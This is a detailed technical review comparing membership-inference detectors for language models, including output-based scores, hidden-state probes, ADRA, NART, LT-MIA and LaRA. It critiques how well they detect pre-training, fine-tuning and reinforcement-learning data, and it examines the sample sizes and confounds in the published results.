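N-gram coverage is the simplest option for a closed model. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* tests it mostly with half of each text as the prompt and 50 sampled continuations. On WikiMIA-2024-Hard, its AUC was 0.55 to 0.64 for LLaMA models, slightly higher than that of methods using output probabilities. On the older WikiMIA, its AUC was on average 95% of the AUC of those methods.

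For GPT-4, coverage had an AUC of 0.84 on WikiMIA-24 but 0.57 on the Hard set, which compares versions of the same articles. For fine-tuning data from the first Tülu models, coverage had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.85, while the plain loss had 0.77 to 0.92. The loss is therefore the better choice for fine-tuning data when a tester can get token probabilities.

Active reconstruction (ADRA), from Yin and colleagues, adds a training stage in which reinforcement learning rewards the model when its continuation resembles either the real ending of a disputed text or one of several endings from other texts. Yin and colleagues expect the model to learn more easily to reproduce endings it has seen before. A variant, ADRA+, gives the real ending more weight when Min-K%++ or a similar score already suggests membership. The final score uses only generated text, but the tester must be able to train the model's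 weights.

The group reports an average improvement of 10.7% over the next-best method. But on a random split of Olympia Math problems, ADRA+ had an AUC of 0.705, compared with 0.703 for the reference loss, which subtracts the base model's loss. The difference was larger on paraphrased problems (0.685 compared with 0.601), so ADRA+ may be more useful to maintainers worried about reworded questions.

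ADRA's highest AUC, 0.984, comes from a student model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The non-members were a Gemini model's answers to the same questions. The student learned to write like R1, so a detector could succeed by recognising R1's style without recognising any particular answer.

Yin et al. and Dai et al. used the same sources for some of their tests, which allows a comparison with probes. The comparison is rough because the samples may differ and only the probe learned from labels.

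| Test set | Probe, best layer | Loss | Reference loss | ADRA+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA-2024-Hard, Qwen2-7B | 0.78 | 0.457 | not reported | 0.606 |
| Tülu 3, Aya prompts | 0.553 | 0.620 | 0.680 | 0.665 |
| Tülu 3, WildChat conversations | 0.605 | 0.518 | 0.662 | 0.656 |

The probe is ahead only on the test set where members are older than non-members. On post-training data, the reference loss beats it without using any labels. The developers' choice of examples could affect every column, but these results give no evidence that the probe finds a signal that is absent from the outputs.

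### Which detector to use

| What the tester has | What to try first | What the evidence supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated text only | N-gram coverage; quiz questions if the facts are new | Some success on fine-tuned models; weak results on matched pre-training texts |
| Token probabilities from a fine-tuned model and its base | Loss ratio or WBC | Strong evidence for output-based detection |
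| Token probabilities and a pre-training text | Loss compared with the best available reference | AUC below 0.7 after one exposure, even with 128 reference models |
| Weights, but no labelled texts | Reference loss, then ADRA if there is enough computing power | Better evidence than for a probe trained through a proxy model |
| Weights and several hundred texts labelled by a random split | Output features and hidden states, separately and together | No published test of what hidden states add |

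The choice between a probe and an output-only detector often depends on which labelled texts are available. An output score needs only enough comparable texts that the model has not seen to set a threshold. An author, for example, can find unseen novels more easily than novels that a developer is known to have used. A probe needs both kinds of text. With only 50 labelled texts, it will easily fit noise, so a single output score or a classifier with a few output features is safer.

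Output scores are more reliable on longer texts because random variation between tokens averages out. In the insertion experiment by Banaei and colleagues, inserting a paper once lowered its loss by about 0.023 nats per token. Suppose the difference in loss between the target model and a reference model varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 1 nat. Over 100 tokens, the average has a standard error of 0.1, more than four times the effect. Over a novel of 100,000 tokens, the standard error is about 0.003, or one-seventh of the effect. An author will therefore get a more reliable result from scoring her whole book than from scoring a single page. But more text doesn't correct for a poor reference model. If the reference model predicts her style less well than the target model does for reasons unrelated to whether the target has seen the book, the error remains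 however many pages she adds.

There is no good evidence that either kind of detector can recognize a text seen once in pre-training. Liu and colleagues' probe and the best output-based score were both only slightly better than guessing on benchmark questions that a model had seen once. Studies report high AUCs for both kinds of detector after several passes of fine-tuning, but the output-based results come from more groups and datasets. A benchmark maintainer who suspects repeated training on the test questions should first compare the model's loss on them with the base model's, and fit a probe only if that comparison is inconclusive.

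## Testing models after supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to predict the tokens of chosen example texts, can enter a membership test in three ways:

- The disputed text was in the fine-tuning data. The model saw it recently, often several times, and the tester can usually compare the model with the base model it came from.
- The text was in the pre-training data, and the developer later fine-tuned the model on other material. This is the usual situation with a released chat model. Comparing it with its base model doesn't help, because both have seen the text.
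- The tester fine-tunes a copy of the model to create known members, as Liu and colleagues do with their proxy, and then applies the resulting probe to pre-training texts.

A detector's success in one of these situations is weak evidence that it will work in the others. Most experiments use texts from the fine-tuning data. Dai and colleagues examine that case most closely, because they measure how SFT changes the inside of the model as well as whether a detector works.

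### Binary probes on released models

Dai's group first tested models as their developers released them. The best AUC was 0.78 on WikiMIA-2024-Hard, but only 0.553 and 0.605 on Tülu 3's Aya and WildChat data. The group reports that the WikiMIA probe clearly beat a text-only classifier, but does not claim this for the Tülu 3 probes.

Only the Tülu 3 figures concern fine-tuning data, and they are low. The paper does not give the number of texts used to calculate them. With 64 texts per group, as in its later WikiMIA tests, the standard error would be 0.05. An AUC of 0.553 would then be one standard error above guessing, and an AUC of 0.605 would be two, without correcting for the choice of the best layer. If the probes were tested on the final release of Tülu 3, its developers had also trained it further after SFT, which may have weakened any trace of the fine-tuning texts.

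### Decodable information, used information and the gap

A yes-or-no probe cannot show whether training changed what a layer contains or how the model uses it. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues measure how well each layer predicts the tokens of a text. Let $y_i$ be a token of the text and $h_i^{(\ell)}$ the hidden state at layer ℓ just before it. They compute three losses for the token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{null}}=-\log q(y_i),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}^{(\ell)}=-\log\,\text{softmax}\bigl(Wh_i^{(\ell)}+b\bigr)_{y_i},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}}^{(\ell)}=-\log\,\text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_i^{(\ell)})\bigr)_{y_i}.$$

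The null loss ignores the hidden state and uses only $q(y_i)$, the token's frequency in the texts used for fitting. The second loss comes from a linear probe with fitted weights *W* and *b*. The third comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's own readout early, without refitting the rescaling step LN or the unembedding matrix $W_U$.

Decodable information *D* is the average improvement of the probe on the null loss, and used information *U* is the average improvement of the model's own readout:

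$$D(\ell)=\overline{\mathcal{L}_{\text{null}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}^{(\ell)}},\qquad U(\ell)=\overline{\mathcal{L}_{\text{null}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}}^{(\ell)}},\qquad G(\ell)=D(\ell)-U(\ell)=\overline{\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}}^{(\ell)}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}^{(\ell)}}.$$

The null loss cancels in the gap *G*. A positive gap means that a linear probe predicts the text from that layer better than the model's own readout does.

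Training usually moves these scores for all similar texts, whether or not the model trained on them. The group therefore takes the change for members and subtracts the change for non-members. If $\Delta X_p$ is the change in a score for text *p* between the base model and the trained model, and *M* and *N* are the sets of members and non-members, the difference-in-differences is

$$\text{DiD}[X]=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p\in M}\Delta X_p-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{p\in N}\Delta X_p.$$

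Here is an invented example at one layer, in nats per token. The null loss is 5.0 throughout.

| | Probe loss | Readout loss | D | U | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members, before | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Members, after | 2.90 | 3.60 | 2.10 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Non-members, before | 3.10 | 4.10 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Non-members, after | 3.05 | 3.90 | 1.95 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
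| Difference-in-differences | | | +0.05 | +0.20 | −0.15 |

Members gained 0.40 in *U*, but non-members gained 0.20 without being in the training data, so only the other 0.20 is specific to membership. Subtracting the non-members' gain also removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one being easier to predict from the start. It doesn't remove a difference in how the groups respond to training, which matters for AIME because the two groups come from different years.

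The scores' names can be misleading. *D* measures how much a layer reveals about the next token, so a text can have a high *D* simply because it is predictable. Only the difference-in-differences relates to whether the model has seen a text, and it compares two groups whose labels the experimenter already knows, so it cannot be used to classify a single text.

*U* at the last layer is also nearly an output score. The early readout there is the model's actual readout, so *U* is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, plus a constant. Its difference-in-differences is the average gap in reference loss between members and non-members, which a tester can compute from token probabilities alone.

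Dai and colleagues fit the probes on four-fifths of the problems and score the remaining fifth, rotating until they have scored every problem. They keep all the tokens of a problem in the same fifth. To keep the probes small, they restrict the probes' classes to tokens that occur in the solutions, plus one catch-all class. This leaves 1,328 classes for AIME and 2,630 for Olympia Math, down from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They apply the same restriction to the null baseline and the readout.

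They also tried a tuned lens, which learns a small correction for each layer before applying the readout. With it, members and non-members differed by 0.196 nats at layer 0, where the states hold little more than the current token, and by only 0.005 nats at the last layer. The learned correction had evidently created most of the early difference, so they kept the logit lens. The same concern partly applies to *D*, because its probe also has fitted weights.

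### What fine-tuning changed

For the controlled test, the group fine-tuned Tulu2-7B on competition problems and used held-out problems as non-members. Binary probes on Olympia Math did no better than chance after SFT, while the loss score reached 0.61.

The experiment could have detected a strong signal but not a modest one, so it does not show that SFT left no trace in the hidden states. The test had 32 members and 32 non-members, which gives the AUC a standard error of 0.07. The split was random, so there was no membership signal to find before SFT, yet the probes' AUCs ranged from 0.29 to 0.55 across layers by chance alone. Even the loss score's AUC of 0.61 is only one and a half standard errors above guessing.

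The token-level measures were more sensitive. Both *D* and *U* rose slightly overall. They shifted more for members than for non-members, and the shifts grew with the number of passes over the data. A separate experiment with Qwen2-7B serves as the comparison for the reinforcement-learning test in the next section. In that experiment, SFT raised *D* in the deep layers by 0.042 nats more for members than for non-members, and *U* by 0.182 nats more. SFT therefore changes both what a linear probe can decode and what the model reads out, and it changes the readout more.

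This favours detectors that use the model's outputs, because the outputs shift more and a comparison with the base model already measures that shift. The shift in *D* is evidence that hidden states change too, but nobody has used it to build a detector that beats the reference loss.

### ADRA changes mainly the readout

Dai's group applied ADRA to a model after one pass of SFT on the competition problems. ADRA, a detector from Yin and colleagues, trains a model to reconstruct disputed texts. This additional training made the reference solutions less probable for both members and non-members. In the later layers, *U* fell by as much as 0.83 nats, which more than halves the typical probability of the correct token.

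The fall was smaller for members. With ADRA+, the variant that uses Min-K%++ as a prior, the difference-in-differences in *U* reached +0.18 nats on AIME and +0.20 on Olympia Math, while *D* showed no comparable shift. Dai and colleagues conclude that ADRA amplifies the readout of information about members. The readout got worse for both groups, so "amplifies" overstates the result, but the contrast with SFT is clear.

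Part of this difference may come from the way ADRA+ assigns rewards. Let $c_{\text{all}}$ be a continuation's best similarity to any ending in a pool that contains the true ending and several decoys, and $c_{\text{decoy}}$ its best similarity to the decoys alone. If *p* is the prior probability of membership, the expected reward is

$$p\,c_{\text{all}}+(1-p)\,c_{\text{decoy}}.$$

Suppose a continuation has a similarity of 0.6 to the true ending and 0.3 to the closest decoy. With a prior of 0.8 the reward is 0.54, and with a prior of 0.4 it is 0.42. Training therefore encourages the model more strongly to stay close to the true ending when a text already looks like a member. On AIME, where Min-K%++ alone has an AUC of 0.783, members will usually get higher priors than non-members. The training could then create some of the difference in readout, even if the weights held no additional trace.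 This is legitimate for a detector, because the prior doesn't use the labels, but it weakens the claim that ADRA+ brings out hidden information. Plain ADRA treats all texts alike and would be a cleaner test, but the main figures are for ADRA+.

Results on WikiMIA-2024-Hard fit this explanation. The prior is no better than chance on this set, with an AUC of 0.506, and reinforcement learning had weaker effects. Dai and colleagues also attribute the weaker effects to the uninformative prior, and add that signals from pre-training may be harder to amplify. As on the competition problems, SFT shifted both *D* and *U* more for members as the number of passes increased.

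### Steering and patching

If membership corresponded to one direction in a layer's vector space, a tester could skip the extra training and instead steer the model by pushing its hidden states along that direction as it runs. Dai's group estimated the direction after SFT by subtracting the average non-member state from the average member state at layer 24, using 32 pairs of texts. Directions estimated from 100 resamples of those pairs were closely aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

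Steering still helped only a little. On 183 other pairs, adding the direction at layer 24 gave an AUC of 0.56, which was not a significant gain. Adding it at every layer from 24 to 27 gave a significant gain, with an AUC of 0.60. When the direction is added at only one layer, later layers seem to cancel most of it. By the last layer, the measure of how much remained was 0.05, compared with 0.75 for random directions.

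Oddly, the binary probe missed this stable direction. A few coordinates with very large values may dominate the averages, in which case resamples would give similar directions whether or not the direction separated members from non-members.

For ADRA, the resampled directions had an average similarity of 0.44 to 0.54. This figure would be about 0.5 if members and non-members did not differ and the noise were spread over many coordinates, because each resample keeps the chance difference in the original sample and adds about as much noise again. The result is therefore consistent with there being no common member direction. ADRA did shift the states consistently, with one component accounting for 78% to 95% of the variance in the shift, but members and non-members mostly moved in the same direction.

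Activation patching tests where in the model ADRA's effect arises. The group ran the base model and the trained model on the same text and swapped their hidden states at one layer. If the effect has fully formed by that layer, putting the trained model's states into the base model should reproduce it, and putting the base model's states into the trained model should remove it. The share of the full effect present after the first swap, minus the share present after the second, should then be near +1. If the effect forms in later layers, the difference should be near −1.

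At layer 8 the difference was negative on both problem sets, with 95% intervals of −1.41 to −0.48 for AIME and −1.20 to −0.63 for Olympia Math. At layer 20 it was positive on Olympia Math, with a 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.93, so the effect on that set forms between layers 8 and 20. *D* had no significant member-specific shift at layers 4 and 8 on Olympia Math, or at layer 4 on AIME. It had a small shift of 0.022 nats at layer 8 on AIME, so a change in what the layer contains may contribute there.

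The layer-20 result for AIME was inconclusive because its denominator, the full effect, was close to zero. A full effect this small is hard to reconcile with the +0.18 shift in *U* at the last layer, since the two should nearly agree. One difference is that *U* uses the restricted vocabulary of 1,328 classes, while the patching test uses all 32,000 tokens. The AIME results deserve little weight because each group has only 16 problems.

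### Why NART reports near-perfect detection

Tan and colleagues also tested models after SFT, but their detector, NART, identified members almost perfectly. The two experiments differ in many respects.

| | Dai and colleagues, binary probe | Tan and colleagues, NART |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts | 32 members, 32 non-members | 1,000 members, 1,000 non-members |
| Exposure | One or more passes | Three or four passes |
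| What it reads | Average or last token at one layer | Last token, usually at all layers |
| Input | The problem and its solution | An instruction, a topic and a 128-token segment |
| Classifier | Logistic regression on 30 components | Triplet network |
| AUC | 0.30–0.55 | 0.965–0.999 |
| AUC of the loss | 0.61 | 0.482–0.531 |

Sample size alone doesn't explain the difference. With 50 labelled texts, logistic regression on NART's activations still had an AUC of at least 0.849, and a signal that strong would have been nearly five standard errors above chance in Dai's test. The logistic regression result also rules out the triplet network as the main reason.

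The number of training passes doesn't explain the gap well either. More passes normally make members easier to detect from the loss, yet the loss score did better in Dai's test than in Tan's.

Averaging over tokens can hide evidence that a model has seen a text, and Chen and colleagues designed their window-based score to avoid this. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, trained several classifiers on the same token-by-token features of fine-tuned models. A classifier that could weight tokens individually had an AUC of 0.925, compared with 0.875 for one that averaged them. These features came from the models' outputs rather than their hidden layers, but a drop of 0.05 is far too small to explain the difference between NART's result and Dai's. Dai's group also tried using the last token instead of an average, with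 no more success.

Liu's template probably helped by making every input end in the same token. NART's prompt cannot help in this way because its instruction comes before the text.

Reducing the hidden states to 30 components could have hurt Dai's probe, because that step keeps the directions in which texts vary most, and those may not separate seen texts from unseen ones. The probe also removed the effect of text length. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap between an AUC of 0.99 and chance.

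NART's results by token position raise another doubt. Probing the first token instead of the last gave an AUC of 0.572 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.594 for Mistral-7B on Wikipedia text, and 0.601 for LLaMA3-8B on news. If "first" means the first token of the whole input, its activations must be identical for members and non-members, because every prompt starts with the same token and nothing comes before it. Yet with 250 test texts in each group, the standard error is 0.026, so 0.601 is almost four standard errors above chance (0.5). Something in the pipeline would then have to be revealing the labels. If "first" means the first token of the segment, the result is less troubling, because the model has already processed the topic.

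### A loss baseline that stays near chance

The loss scores in Tan's experiments are also lower than in other work on fine-tuned models.

| Study | Passes | AUC of the loss | AUC of Min-K% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tan and colleagues | 3–4 | 0.482–0.531 | 0.563–0.717 |
| Chen and colleagues, six synthetic sets | 3 | 0.553–0.592 | 0.581–0.600 |
| Ilić and colleagues, seven transformers | 3 | 0.529–0.768 | not reported |
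| Dai and colleagues, Qwen2-7B on MATH-500 | 1 | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| Dai and colleagues, Qwen2-7B on MATH-500 | 2 | 0.908 | 0.916 |

A weak loss score after three passes is not unusual in itself, and Tan's group used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, less than half that of Chen's and Ilić's groups. It is stranger that Min-K% beats loss by up to 0.2 in Tan's experiments, since both use the same token probabilities and their scores differ by less than 0.03 in the other studies.

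The generated text also suggests that the models' outputs contained more evidence of training than the loss score detected. Tan and colleagues measured how closely each fine-tuned model's output matched the real text using BLEU-4, a score based on shared phrases. For arXiv papers, Mistral-7B scored 0.412 on training texts and 0.339 on unseen ones, and LLaMA3-8B scored 0.392 and 0.338. Both gaps are larger than Tan and colleagues' description of the differences as below 0.03. The loss score for Mistral-7B on the same set had an AUC of 0.482. Average BLEU-4 scores do not determine an AUC, but a model that reproduces its training texts noticeably better should usually predict them better too.

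The loss baseline may therefore be too low, which would exaggerate the gap between activations and outputs. A low baseline would not explain NART's own scores. Liu's simpler probe, which Tan's group ran on the same fine-tuned models, had AUCs of 0.721 to 0.839. Those results are probably a safer guide to what a probe can achieve after a few passes, although any fault in how the pipeline extracts activations could affect them too.

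### When other training came later

Later training may overwrite the trace that a pre-training text leaves in a model. Duan and colleagues saw this within a single pre-training run. They tested the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's step-99,000 checkpoint on texts it had seen at different points in training. Scores based on the model's outputs detected the most recent texts best, and their AUCs fell gradually to a plateau for older texts.

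Tan and colleagues ran the closest experiment for activations. They fine-tuned each model in several rounds, fitted NART on activations from the updated model, and tested it on texts from the first round. These are the AUCs after three and six rounds:

| First-round texts | GPT2-xl | LLaMA3-8B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 0.993, then 0.983 | 0.979, then 0.949 | 0.998, then 0.974 |
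| News | 0.971, then 0.843 | 0.934, then 0.871 | 0.991, then 0.919 |
| arXiv | 0.984, then 0.970 | 0.995, then 0.990 | 0.990, then 0.989 |

After later training, detection was harder in every case, most of all for news. At a 5% false-positive rate, the share of first-round news articles that NART detected fell from 86% to 63% with GPT2-xl and from 96% to 58% with Mistral-7B. Later training should not have had such a consistent effect if NART were responding only to a fixed difference between the two groups of texts. The drop may mean that the trace faded, that a detector fitted on a newer version suits older members less well, or both. Refitting the detector on first-round texts, using the final model, would separate these two causes.

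Six rounds of fine-tuning are also a mild test, because a model that saw a text early in pre-training may train on trillions more tokens before going through the developer's post-training.

Yin and colleagues tested whether pre-training texts could still be detected after a model's post-training. They used Olmo3-7B-Instruct, with arXiv papers from its published pre-training mix as members and later papers as non-members. ADRA+ had an AUC of 0.924, the loss 0.711, and Min-K%++ 0.374, which is well below chance. The loss and Min-K%++ are computed from the same outputs, so their opposite results suggest that the two groups differ in something besides membership. Because the groups also differ in date, the test cannot show how much of a trace survived post-training.

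If the base model is public, a tester who wants to know whether a text was in the pre-training data should test that model. The fine-tuned model was trained on the same data, but its later training can only complicate the result. An author whose book may have been used in either stage should run two tests, one on the base model and one comparing the two models.

It is harder to detect whether a text was used in fine-tuning if the model had already seen it in pretraining. LT-MIA, the classifier from Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, had an average AUC of 0.908 on held-out transformers, but only 0.781 for Llama-2-7B on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They suggest that the base model had already learned these articles, so fine-tuning changed little. This may be right, but LT-MIA reached 0.966 on the same set for Mistral-7B, which had probably seen Wikipedia in pretraining too.

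### Using fine-tuned members to find pre-training members

A probe trained on texts used in fine-tuning is useful for detecting pre-training texts only if both kinds of training leave a similar trace. LT-MIA provides the best evidence that a trace can generalise, though it uses only the models' outputs. For each token, it compares the fine-tuned model with its base model through 154 features, including both models' losses and the ranks of likely tokens. Its developers trained it on ten transformer models, each fine-tuned on three collections of text, and tested it on other models and texts.

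| Detector | Average AUC, seven held-out transformers | TPR at 1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | 0.622 | 3.6% |
| Reference loss | 0.760 | 5.6% |
| EZ-MIA | 0.887 | 23.0% |
| LT-MIA | 0.908 | 37.5% |

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes EZ-MIA, which needs no labels and measures how probabilities shift at tokens the model gets wrong. LT-MIA was trained only on transformers, but it worked on three models that aren't ordinary transformers, with AUCs of 0.936 to 0.972. It wasn't trained on computer code either, and its average AUC there was 0.865.

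This generality depended on varied training data. With 18,000 examples from a single model and collection, the classifier had an AUC of 0.998 on new texts from that combination but 0.796 on other combinations. With the same number of examples spread over 30 combinations, it reached 0.860 on others. Liu's probe and NART both learn from one model at a time, so their scores on that model are a poor guide to their performance on others. The classifier also achieved its near-perfect 0.998 within one fine-tuned model without using activations, although it had far more labelled texts than NART.

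Ilić and colleagues did not test whether these results extend to pre-training, and they fine-tuned all their target models in nearly the same way, with three passes over the data, a batch size of 16 and one learning rate. The most important features compared the fine-tuned model with its base model. Shuffling these features lowered the AUC by 0.39 on transformers, while shuffling features of the fine-tuned model alone lowered it by 0.26. This comparison isn't possible for pre-training texts unless the developer has released an earlier checkpoint.

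Liu and colleagues ran the direct test of transfer. In its cleanest version, their probe was only slightly better than guessing on benchmark questions that a model had seen once or twice in pre-training. Its better results came from sets that differ by date. NART's high scores on pre-trained models are not evidence of transfer, because Tan's group fitted those detectors on texts known to be in the pre-training data.

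A probe fitted on fine-tuned members should therefore not be trusted on pre-training members. If it gives an author's novel a low score, the model may still have trained on the book, because the probe may detect a kind of trace that pre-training doesn't leave. A high score could reflect the book's style or age rather than its use in training.

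## Testing models after reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem several times and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. It does not use the reference solution, even if there is one, so a model can train on a benchmark question without learning to predict the words of its published solution.

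GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, weights each attempt by its advantage, which compares its reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns essentially nothing from the question. A question can therefore count as a member, because it was in the prompt pool, without leaving a trace in the model.

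### A controlled test on MATH-500

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with GRPO on 640 problems, including 64 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. These 64 were the members. They held out another 64 from the same set. They chose only problems that the model sometimes solved in 32 attempts, so the advantages would not all be 0 at the start. The reward was 1 for a correct answer plus 0.05 for putting an answer in the required box.

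The run made two passes over the pool, and 59 of the 64 members contributed to at least one update. The table sets the AUCs of two scores, computed on the reference solutions, beside those from the group's SFT run described earlier:

| Model | Loss | Min-K% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.491 | 0.492 |
| SFT, one pass | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| SFT, two passes | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| RLVR, one pass | 0.493 | 0.490 |
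| RLVR, two passes | 0.494 | 0.500 |

The group scored the same problems before and after training, which let it measure the change in the loss score's AUC precisely. The change was 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to 0.016, so the small sample doesn't explain the RLVR result.

RLVR raised the loss on the reference solutions by 0.24 nats per token after one pass and 0.56 after two, but by almost the same amount for members and non-members. The difference between the groups stayed below 0.01 nats, compared with 0.16 after SFT. The model apparently moved away from the style of the reference solutions in general.

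The measurements inside the model look similar. *U* measures how well the model's own readout predicts the reference solution, and *D* measures what a linear probe can decode. At the last layer, *U* fell by 0.53 nats after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.13 under SFT. In the deep layers, the member-specific part of the change was only 0.028 nats for *U* and 0.002 for *D*.

Accuracy gave a faint sign of membership. Before training, the model solved members in 14.1% of attempts and non-members in 13.2%. After training, it solved members in 17.0% and non-members in 8.8%, so the gap widened from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 15.9). More than half of the widening came from the model getting worse at non-members. Its accuracy on members also stayed far below its 71.8% average over the whole pool in the second pass. The members may have been much harder than the other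 problems, or the test may have used different prompts.

A loss score near chance is no evidence that a question was absent from RLVR. The loss can still reveal reinforcement learning when the reward depends on the text itself, as in ADRA.

The experiment does not show whether a membership probe would work. Dai's group did not fit one to the RLVR model, and *D* concerns only the reference solution, which the training never used. Training could have left a trace in the hidden states at the end of the question, where the model starts to choose an approach, or in those computed while it writes its own answer. A tester could fit a probe to either set of states using the same 64 members and 64 non-members, but with so few texts the probe would detect only a strong signal.

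### LaRA: how hidden states respond to edits

In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trace without training a classifier. They expected a model to depend unusually heavily on the key details of a question it had memorised, and to react unusually little to rewording. GPT-4o-mini writes several questions similar to the disputed one, blanks out important information in each, and paraphrases the blanked versions. At every layer, the method averages the tested model's hidden states over the tokens of each version and computes three features.

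Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the average hidden state when question *i* loses its key information, with $i=0$ for the disputed question. The first two features are

$$\text{RSM}=\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert-\text{mean}_i\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}{\text{std}_i\lVert\Delta_i\rVert},\qquad \text{DC}=\cos(\Delta_0,\bar\Delta),$$

where the means and standard deviation cover only the similar questions, and $\bar\Delta$ is their average change. If three similar questions move by 3, 4 and 5 and the disputed one by 6, RSM (representation shift magnitude) is 2. DC (directional collapse) is high when the disputed question moves in the same direction as the others. RSI (representation stability index) measures how widely the paraphrases of the blanked question scatter around their average, again relative to the similar questions. Despite its name, a high RSI means less stability.

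To combine the features, the method compresses extreme values and standardises each feature at each layer against known non-members, using medians so that outliers matter less. It then reverses the sign of RSI and averages the values across all features and layers.

Gwak's group tested three released models whose RL training data is public. For each model, they used 30 problems from that data as members and the 30 problems of AIME 2026 as non-members.

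| Detector | Eurus-2-7B | LIMR | Olmo-3.1-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Min-K% | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| LaRA | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| LaRA with Self-Critique | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Self-Critique, described below, uses the model's behaviour. Three other baselines (ReCaLL, Min-K%++ and CDD, which compares sampled answers) scored between 0.29 and 0.64. The paper's headline gains are 9.6% in AUC and 3.5 times as many members caught at a 5% false-positive rate. These figures match LaRA's lead over perplexity on LIMR. With 30 texts in each group, the standard error is 0.075, so the lead of 0.07 in AUC could be due to chance. LaRA does worse than perplexity on Eurus and is close to guessing on Olmo.

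The two sets of problems also differed before the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model used for comparison, solved 8 of the 30 Eurus members within five attempts but only 1 of the non-members. For LIMR the counts were 6 and 0. One supposedly Olympiad-level member requires calculating by what percentage a price of $8.50 exceeds one of $5.50. A detector could score well by separating easy problems from hard ones. Running LaRA on the base model would show how much of its AUC comes from that.

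A second test used two kinds of logic puzzle, with members and non-members of the same kind. LaRA's AUCs were 0.78 to 0.82 on LIMR and 0.62 to 0.72 on Eurus. This is better evidence, at least for LIMR, but the puzzle benchmark's creators say they generated the non-members separately, so the split may not be fully random. The detection rates also suggest that LaRA scored only 23 to 26 members where Self-Critique scored 30, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same questions.

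The paper also seems inconsistent about which direction of each feature indicates membership. The score counts a high DC as evidence of membership, yet an appendix reports that members of LIMR's training set had *lower* DC than non-members, by about one standard deviation. A difference of that size should give DC alone an AUC of about 0.24, or 0.76 with the sign reversed, but the paper reports 0.71. The appendix also reports higher RSI for LIMR's members, whereas the score counts a low RSI as evidence of membership. Either the plots and the score follow different conventions or the description of one of them is wrong. Anyone reimplementing LaRA should choose the signs using one model and test them on another.

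### Detectors that sample the model's answers

The other published detectors look for changes in how a model answers. RLVR tends to make a model settle on a few successful approaches to a problem, an effect known as policy collapse. Policy collapse also happens on problems outside the training data, so a detector must distinguish them from training problems by the degree of collapse.

**Self-Critique.** Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, have the model answer a question, then show it that answer and ask for a different approach. If training has fixed one approach, the second answer should resemble the first. The method records the entropy of the model's prediction at each token, which gives a sequence $E_1$ for the first answer and $E_2$ for the second. The score is

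$$\cos(E_1,E_2)\times\frac{\min(|E_1|,|E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|,|E_2|)},$$

with zeros added to the end of the shorter sequence. Without the first answer as an anchor, detection fell almost to chance.

Tao's group planted questions from two years of AIME and two sets of logic puzzles in RL training data. Their detection method, Self-Critique, had an average AUC of 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 on DeepSeek-Math-7B, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 for the best existing method. Each AIME test had only 15 members and 15 non-members, so its AUC has a standard error of 0.11. The puzzle tests, with 50 of each, are more reliable.

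**Min-kNN Distance.** Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, need only generated text. They sample 32 answers to a question and compute the edit distance $D_{ij}$ between every pair, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The score is the average of the ten smallest nearest-neighbour distances:

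$$\text{Min-}k\text{NN}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i\in S}\min_{j\neq i}D_{ij},$$

where *S* contains the ten answers with the closest neighbours. A low value suggests membership. The average AUC over eight models was 0.70, with a range from 0.57 to 0.80.

The group trained a model for about six passes over the training data to see what converges in its answers. They counted the three-word runs of mathematical reasoning that recurred in at least half of the model's answers to a question. The total rose from 856 early in training to 4,673 for training questions, and from 840 to 3,476 for unseen ones. Most of the convergence therefore also occurred on unseen questions, and only the additional convergence on training questions can indicate membership.

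For the four released models, the members came from RL training sets and the non-members mostly from hard benchmarks such as AIME. Easier questions probably get more uniform answers, which would give members low scores even if training had no effect. Paraphrasing the members barely lowered the AUC, from 0.72 to 0.71, but this doesn't rule out difficulty as the cause, because paraphrasing doesn't change how hard a question is. Tests on the other four models, which were trained on planted logic puzzles, avoid most of this problem and gave an average AUC of 0.68.

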